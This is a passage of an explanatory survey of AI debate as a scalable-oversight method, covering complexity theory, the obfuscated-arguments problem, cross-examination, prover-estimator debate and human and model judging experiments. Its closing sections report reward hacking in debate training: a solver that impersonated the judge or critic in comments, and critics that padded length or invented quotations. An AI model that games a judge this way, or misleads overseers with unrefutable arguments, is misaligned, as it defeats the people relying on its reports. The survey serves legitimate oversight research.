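Simply allowing interruptions increased the amount of communication in all three tasks. In a version of the meeting task with a larger model as the listener, the listener interrupted during the first piece of a message 88 per cent of the time, although a typical message had nearly four pieces. It then had to ask for what it had missed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 to 15 messages. In the word game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its next guess was wrong.

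The trained listener learned from simulated conversations. For each possible interruption, the researchers estimated whether stopping there would reduce the total number of tokens without lowering the success rate, and they trained the model to interrupt only at those points. This cut the number of tokens in the debate by 49 per cent. Telling the speakers to be concise cut it by 46 per cent without any training, so a designer should probably try that first. The trained listener also had a higher success rate in the debate, but the reported uncertainty of 5 to 9 points on these figures is too large to establish a gain in accuracy.

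When all three agents in the meeting task could interrupt each other, the average message shrank from 103 to 64 tokens, but the conversation grew from 13 to 20 rounds, which erased most of the saving. The real saving may have been even smaller, because these figures include only the tokens written, not the growing conversation that agents had to reread in every extra round.

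## Debate before a judge: one speech, fixed turns and cross-examination

In a judged debate, a judge chooses the answer, whereas in the debates described so far the language models chose it themselves. AI researchers study this format because people may have to check the work of systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. A person advised by only one such system has little protection against wrong advice. If a second system is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, the person may be able to recognise the right answer even if they could not work it out alone.

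### The rules and the first test

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a strong incentive to contradict the other's exaggerations. In Crawford and Sobel's budget example, nobody could contradict a department head who exaggerated.

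In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who hears only the opening answers picks Bali because it sounds warmer, one who stops after Alice's objection picks Alaska, and one who also hears Bob's reply goes back to Bali. A fixed number of turns can therefore favour whoever speaks last. Ideally, the debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

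The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The classifier was right 59 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 89 per cent when the agents chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48 and 85 per cent.

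The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so the format itself ruled out false evidence. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how much the opponent contributed, because a single honest agent might have chosen equally useful pixels.

### From one checkable message to many turns

The theoretical argument for taking turns comes from complexity theory, which groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, a short message can let such an algorithm confirm it. For example, finding out whether a very large sudoku has a solution can take a long time, but a completed grid is quick to check.

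PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A list of winning moves wouldn't prove this, because the opponent could reply differently. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

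Suppose the judge follows a polynomial-time procedure *H* to decide whether the answer to a question *q* is yes. If Alice can make one statement *x*, she can establish a yes when

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

In words, some statement passes the judge's check. If Bob can then reply with *y*, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Alice now needs a statement that passes the check whatever Bob says. Each additional turn adds a "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the judge can settle a wider range of questions.

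| Statements before the verdict | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P |
| One | NP |
| A fixed number, *n* | Level *n* of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between P and PSPACE |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | PSPACE |

A counting problem shows how the turns help. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They then repeat this with the half he picked.

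| Disputed range | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 up to 7, then 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 up to 11, then 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 up to 13, then 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. A dispute over the first trillion numbers would take about 40 halvings. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have found nothing to dispute.

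The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the debate has as many turns as the problem requires. It also assumes that the judge has a procedure suited to the problem and never makes a mistake in applying it. But a human judge has ordinary skills and prejudices, and many disputes never narrow to a fact that the judge can check. The theorem therefore shows what turns could achieve under ideal conditions, but it can't be used to predict how well they will work with people.

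### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest format, in which each side makes one argument. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Experienced writers who had read a story argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. They earned a bonus when a reader chose their answer.

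The 194 readers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, they could consult the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments. Readers were most accurate with the story and quotations and least accurate with the story alone, so the quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, also from 2022, added a counter-argument to each side. Its 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes for each judgement. The table shows the results when judges were paid to abstain only if they were less than 60 per cent sure. The remaining answers were abstentions.

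| | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening material | 74.8% right, 17.1% wrong | 72.8% right, 20.4% wrong |
| After the counter-arguments or their quotations | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When payments encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, about 13 or 14 per cent of answers were wrong, with or without arguments.

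One of the questions shows why a genuine quotation may not settle a dispute. A machine in a story wants to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed, and the wrong answer says the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the machine's worry that its masters would be displeased if a passenger arrived damaged. The writer with the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a text, but a judge can reasonably be suspicious if an opponent who can read the text quotes nothing to contradict the claim.

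### Hiding the text and adding an opponent

Julian Michael and colleagues used the same kind of questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) but found that debate helped judges. Their judges couldn't read the story. The debaters wrote freely and supported their claims with quotations, and the judge could question them between turns and decide when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning a consultant.

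*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists three explanations that Michael's team gave for the difference from the 2022 experiments: the debates were longer, the judge could ask questions, and the debaters had a larger advantage over the judge. Hiding the text probably mattered a lot, because a judge who can't see it has to get every fact about it from the debaters. The judges in the second 2022 experiment were already right in about four out of five cases when they gave an answer, so arguments had little room to help.

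Akbir Khan and colleagues tested language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges again couldn't see the story, and software marked the debaters' quotations that matched it exactly. After reading a debate, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent. With neither the story nor a debate, they scored 48 and 60 per cent respectively.

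Some of Khan's debates were static, with a fixed script of turns, and others let the judge ask questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that questions had no significant effect on accuracy, either in Khan's work or in its own preliminary tests. If so, letting the judge ask questions is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results.

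These debates could work partly because the marked quotations showed the judge which words were in the story. The judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) is in a similar position, because only the debaters can see the images. They describe what they see, and an eloquent model that invents details can mislead the judge.

### What a single adviser is a test of

Comparing debate with consultancy is meant to show the effect of an opponent. The comparison is also realistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who use AI today get an answer from one model and have to decide whether to accept it. But the result depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer and how readily the judge believes it.

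Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90 per cent of the time, whatever it says. If the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent of cases, however capable the consultant is. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, the same judge is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of cases. A debate in which the judge is right 70 per cent of the time would beat consultancy with assigned answers but lose to open consultancy.

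The example is realistic, because the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment in which the model judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen's team therefore trained a better-calibrated judge and repeated the comparison. Debate was still the only format in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger, so the advantage of having an opponent didn't depend entirely on a gullible judge.

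Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and direct answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models in every role. Debate did better than a consultant with an assigned answer, and better than direct answering on reading questions where only the debaters could see the text. It did not consistently beat direct answering on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw the whole problem. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters bringing hidden evidence to the judge, which is useful but easier than helping a judge reason about evidence it can already see.

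### Arguments too large to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of each range contains the mistake. If he can tell that the total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half, he has to guess at each of the four divisions, and he reaches the false claim in one debate out of 16. In the others he disputes a true claim, and Alice wins. With a trillion numbers, he would have to guess correctly 40 times in a row.

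Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. They had organised debates between people about simple but counter-intuitive physics questions. Debaters defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't refute briefly, even when the opponents knew the conclusion was wrong.

For example, suppose Alice presents a calculation with 100 steps, one of which is false, and each step takes an expert a day to check. Bob can challenge three steps. If he can't tell which one is false, he has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a calculation with 100 correct steps would look the same. Bob also can't help the judge by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say that about the correct calculation.

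Alice may not know where the mistake is either. She could have generated many plausible calculations and kept one that reached the conclusion she wanted. In that case the theorem doesn't apply in practice, because it assumes that Bob can always find the flaw. With limited computing power, constructing a misleading argument may be easier than refuting it.

Anthropic (2023) described debates without formal divisions, which take place in a single transcript and have the judge evaluate the entire argument instead of one disputed point. The company expected this format to be less brittle, but acknowledged that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and others might be impossible. For example, a judge could never read a count of a trillion numbers from start to finish, but could decide it in 40 divisions if the opposing debater knew what to dispute.

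### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano also proposed a rule change called cross-examination, which stops debaters from altering the meaning of an earlier statement. Without it, Alice could say that a trip to Bali is cheap, then claim she was talking about hotels if Bob shows that the flights are expensive, or about flights if he attacks the hotel prices.

A lawyer can ask a witness to clarify a statement, but the witness may guess where the question is leading. With language models, software can go further by keeping a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement:

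1. Alice makes a claim, and the software saves her state at that point.
2. After hearing more of her case, Bob asks the saved copy what the claim meant.
3. The copy answers without seeing anything that happened later in the debate.
4. Bob can show the judge the answer if it contradicts what Alice says now.

In the example, Bob asks the copy whether "cheap" includes flights. The copy doesn't know whether Bob is about to attack the flights or the hotels, so it can't choose the more convenient answer. The later Alice must then stand by the copy's answer.

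Cross-examining a copy of a debater works only if the copy is faithful to the debater and has no access to the later debate. The judge also has to recognise a contradiction, which may be difficult in a technical dispute. Cross-examination doesn't solve the 100-step problem, because Alice can define every term clearly and still not know which step is false, and her copy would give the same honest answer.

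### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed the opponent's task from finding the false step to giving sensible probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
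4. The prover divides that claim into smaller ones, and the two continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

In the 100-step calculation, the estimator can give every step a 99 per cent probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is badly wrong. But a prover that can't tell the false step from the others can't improve on the 99 per cent estimate for any step, so it gains nothing by making the argument too complicated for its opponent.

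The same treatment can hurt an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator might give each a probability of 99 per cent. The prover gains little by correcting any one estimate, because each is off by only one point, but together they reduce the probability of the conclusion to 37 per cent. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the probabilities. An argument is stable if its conclusion needs any 60 of 100 independent observations to be correct, but not if it needs every step in a long argument to be correct.

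It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The protocol also assumes that the estimator has about as much computing power as the prover, that the judge is right about the smallest claims, and that training brings both models close to their best strategies. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train models for such a game, doesn't guarantee the last of these. Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses obfuscation in theory, under these conditions, and the 2026 experiments described below use much simpler exchanges.

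### People and models as judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tested debate with 507 people and several AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each made three statements of up to 100 words, written at the same time as its opponent's. Neither debater had a text that the judges couldn't see, but both probably knew more than the human judges. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

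| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41 | 58 |
| People, consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72 | 48 |

People improved by a statistically significant amount after a debate, which goes against the null results from 2022 and suggests that debate can help people even without a hidden text. But the people in the debate condition started 10 points lower, so they had more room to improve. The final scores of 58 and 49 per cent come from about 90 and 80 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and 58 per cent is not far above guessing.

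The results for models are mixed, as they were in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate was not quite significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

Some of the human judges also discussed the debate in groups of two to four. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read the debate, and was 62 per cent after the discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Combining independent answers by vote was at least as useful as further conversation, as in several of the multi-agent debates without a judge.

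### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help a model judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, using the same model, said whether the solution was right and argued for its view, and a weaker model then judged the solution. The critic could agree with the solution, so the format was closer to an independent review than to a contest between assigned sides. They compared this format with open consultancy, in which only the model that wrote the solution argued for it.

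Judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Where it helped, judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions.

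In every successful pair, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts, the successful judges did their own checking at least 91 per cent of the time when a critic was present. The two unsuccessful judges did so between 16 and 53 per cent of the time, less than when there was no critic. They seem to have summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a reliable rule.

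Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also found that a judge's performance in debates rose with its general ability, while a debater's ability made little difference to the debater's success. Stronger debaters may not help a weak judge if they can argue better for either side.

### Whether the rebuttal is worth a turn

Elasky's team found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6 per cent of the judge's verdicts in the three successful pairs and had no measurable effect on the score. Counter-arguments also made no difference in the two-turn experiment from 2022. A solution, one independent criticism and a judge may be enough for a single verdict.

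Rebuttals may matter more when models learn from the verdicts. A model that earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its solution can learn to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model without the correct answers as the judge.

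Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

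Letting the solver reply to the critic gave no further advantage with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a critic raised accuracy and a rebuttal raised it further, almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critic alone. A judge that can't check the mathematics itself depends more on what the debaters say, and the rebuttal gives it an answer to false criticism.

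Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that the value of a rebuttal also depends on the task. It generated many solutions and selected those the judge ranked highest, which imitates some of the pressure of training without training any models. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles but made results worse on formal mathematical proofs.

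The group then gave the solver extra room to think, equal to the length of the added turns. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions across the three subjects, so these differences between tasks need confirmation.

Kenton and Janzer's team also had to limit the length of the criticism. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic also learned to invent quotations from the solution. Since the solution is available as text, software that marks exact matches, like Khan's, could catch these without shortening the criticism.
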